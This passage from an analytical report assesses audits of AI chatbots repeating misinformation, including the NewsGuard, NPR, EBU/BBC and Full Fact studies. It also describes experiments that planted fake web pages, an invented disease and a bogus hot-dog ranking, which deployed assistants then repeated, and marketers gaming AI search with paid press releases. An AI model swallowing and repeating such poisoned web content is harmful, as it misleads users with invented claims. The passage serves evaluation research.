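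A third of the prompts ask for misinformation, and a model that complies may still identify the claim as false if asked directly. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends these prompts by saying that propagandists use chatbots this way. That is a fair reason to include them, but not to average their results with those from honest questions, since the two kinds of user are surely not equally common. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the results, since it promotes its own product, NewsGuard AI, by citing an average rate of 35 percent for its competitors.

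The sharpest dispute is over a March 2025 audit in which NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated falsehoods from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, in 33 percent of answers. Some people suspected "grooming", in which propagandists flood the web with text so that models will learn it or find it. In April 2025, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* tested four chatbots with 13 prompts, each repeated four times in each of two cities, and found that only 21 of 416 answers, or 5 percent, supported the false claim.

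Three of their 13 prompts concerned claims that reputable media had widely debunked, which made the test easier. That can't explain the difference, because even if all 21 failures came from the other ten prompts, the failure rate on those would be only 6.6 percent. Scoring probably explains more of it. The researchers accuse NewsGuard of counting answers as failures even when they flagged a claim as disinformation, and of using obscure prompts without publishing the full set. NewsGuard replies that it tests claims in the month they spread, and that chatbots improve once debunkings appear. This is consistent with an informal retest by a writer for UTS (2025), who tried two of NewsGuard's prompts and found that ChatGPT and Copilot called both claims false and linked to fact-checkers. However, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got misinformation from several chatbots both before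 and after it had published its own checks.

The answers in the 2025 experiment linked to Pravda sites 34 times, always in response to narrow questions about details that mainstream media had not covered. Questions about the three widely debunked claims produced no such links. The researchers call these gaps data voids, meaning topics on which a search finds little reliable material, and think they explain the links better than grooming does. The evidence for this is decent, though it rests on 13 prompts. The two explanations also overlap, since a propagandist can create a void by inventing a story that no one else has reason to report.

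*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a newer audit by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, compares chatbots with the search engines that people would otherwise use. It covers 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. In July 2026 the testers asked six chatbots two questions about each narrative, one neutral and one that assumed it was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had shelled. On average, the chatbots debunked the claims about three quarters of the time. The AI summaries at the top of search results did worse. Google's debunked most of the claims, but Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them.

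The comparison with search engines used a lenient standard for both AI answers and search results. An AI answer failed only if nothing in it challenged the story, and a page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the story uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, and the summaries failed more often. A page of results passes if it has one accurate link, even if nobody clicks on it, so the test, if anything, overstates how well search engines perform.

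The stricter score, which gave the three-quarters figure, flags answers that the comparison misses. For example, when asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. A warning that no official had confirmed the number of soldiers appeared in the sixth paragraph of the answer.

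Google objected that queries like these are "rare". That may well be right, but rare queries can still produce many failures. If a service handled a billion queries a week and one in a thousand concerned a false story of this kind, a failure rate of one quarter would produce 250,000 bad answers every week. Google could settle the matter by publishing how often such queries occur.

NewsGuard and NPR both start from false claims, so they measure something close to an acceptance rate. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), starts from questions that audiences had asked. The EBU and the BBC recruited 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, which put 30 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025. Journalists judged 2,709 answers in 14 languages and found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of them.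 Sourcing problems were the most common (31 percent of answers), followed by problems with accuracy (20 percent) and missing context (14 percent).

The 20 percent covers any significant error in facts or quotations, including errors that the assistant made up and figures that had gone out of date, so it does not measure how often assistants believe falsehoods. Significant problems other than sourcing appeared in 47 percent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Some errors did come from false text. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical radio sketch as if it were reporting. Someone collecting misinformation would probably have left that sketch out, because nobody wrote it to deceive.

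Two features of the design may have raised the figures. The questions began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Ordinary users don't add this request, and it gives an assistant one more thing to get wrong. The judges also worked for broadcasters, which are campaigning for more control over how AI companies use their content. Neither feature explains why Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of answers while no other assistant exceeded 24 percent. The assistants have also changed since the test. In the BBC's part of it, the share of answers with a significant problem had already fallen to 37 percent by mid-2025, from 51 percent in an earlier round.

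Full Fact has begun a smaller benchmark of everyday civic questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers to 22 of them. No model repeated the core misinformation behind some of the more sensitive questions, such as those on asylum support. The recurring faults were outdated information and rules for one part of the United Kingdom presented as if they applied everywhere. Twenty-two questions can't establish what is typical, but these faults look more like those the EBU found than like propaganda. If that holds more widely, tests should give more weight to outdated and misapplied facts than they do now.

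### False pages planted on the web

Some people have tested deployed systems by publishing a falsehood online and waiting for the systems to pick it up. The falsehood is synthetic, but it reaches the model the same way as any other web content.

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania. They published two blog posts and two preprints about it in early 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. In the preprints, they thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and in at least one they stated that the whole paper was made up. By April 2024, Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini was attributing it to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit.

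Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist, wrote a blog post ranking technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, putting himself first and citing a championship that doesn't exist. Landymore reports in *It's Comically Easy to Trick ChatGPT Into Saying Things About People* that in less than a day, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI summaries were repeating the ranking, though Claude did not. Some answers noted that it might be a joke until Germain added a line to the post saying that it was not satire.

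Only the planted texts discussed bixonimania or ranked reporters at eating hot dogs, so a search for either subject would find nothing else. A false claim about a well-covered subject would have to compete with accurate pages. Nobody counted how many questions or planted pages failed to produce the false answer. The experiments show that deployed systems could accept text with glaring signs of fakery, but they don't provide an acceptance rate or an exposure rate.

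Businesses can use Germain's trick to promote themselves. In one consultant's example, Google's AI results for the best hair transplant clinics in Turkey drew on press releases distributed by a paid service. People probably ask for product recommendations far more often than about Russian shelling, so self-serving marketing may cause more failures than propaganda does. Misinformation benchmarks barely cover this kind of marketing.

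Planting a false page on the public web tests searching, ranking and reading together, which few benchmarks do. It can also mislead bystanders, as happened when some scientists cited the bixonimania preprints in their own papers. Adding the false page to a private copy of the web would give the tester the same control without that harm, provided the test uses the product's own search program.

### The case for synthetic tests

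None of the audits could replace synthetic tests. Each NewsGuard round covers ten claims, too few to tell whether a model has improved since the last round. A developer who changes a prompt needs results the same day, from enough items to detect a difference of a few points, and has to know that the items haven't become easier since the last test because someone published a debunking. Generated falsehoods meet these needs. They also allow the matched designs described in the previous section, which natural text alone does not.

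The case for synthetic tests is strongest when the event is rare. If a fraudulent payment request arrives once in 100,000 queries, a tester sampling real traffic would have to read about 10 million queries to find 100. Constructing the 79 requests for credentials and payments in Kanaan's experiment took almost no effort by comparison. A synthetic test can also cover an attack that nobody has tried yet, for which there is no natural data. The acceptance rate from such a test may be off by a factor of two or three, but when a single failure would be very damaging, that is still far better than having no estimate.

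Another argument for synthetic tests is that people who spread falsehoods now use language models, so the text in these tests may be coming to resemble what deployed systems read. NPR reports that at least one pro-Kremlin site publishes more articles than before because its operators use generative AI. NewsGuard counts 3.6 million articles from the Pravda network in 2024, many of them AI-generated, which spread 207 false claims, an average of more than 17,000 articles per claim. The experiments on conflicting sources showed that models can respond strongly to repeated text. Only a synthetic test can vary the number of copies while keeping everything else the same.

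These counts show that machines write a lot of false text, but not what share of the total it makes up. Estimating that share would require judging the truth and authorship of a random sample of web pages, and programs that detect machine writing make mistakes. The number of articles is also a poor measure of exposure, since a search system may never return most of them.

A false article that a propagandist generates with a language model is still natural misinformation, because nobody made it for a test. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports NewsGuard's finding that the Pravda sites produce no original content and instead collect it from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Many of the articles could still be AI-generated if models translate or rewrite the collected stories. In that case, the models would be rewording claims that people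 chose because they expected somebody to believe them. The closest synthetic equivalent is a real claim that a model has reworded. Propagandists' use of language models does not make a random name swapped into a Wikipedia paragraph any more realistic.
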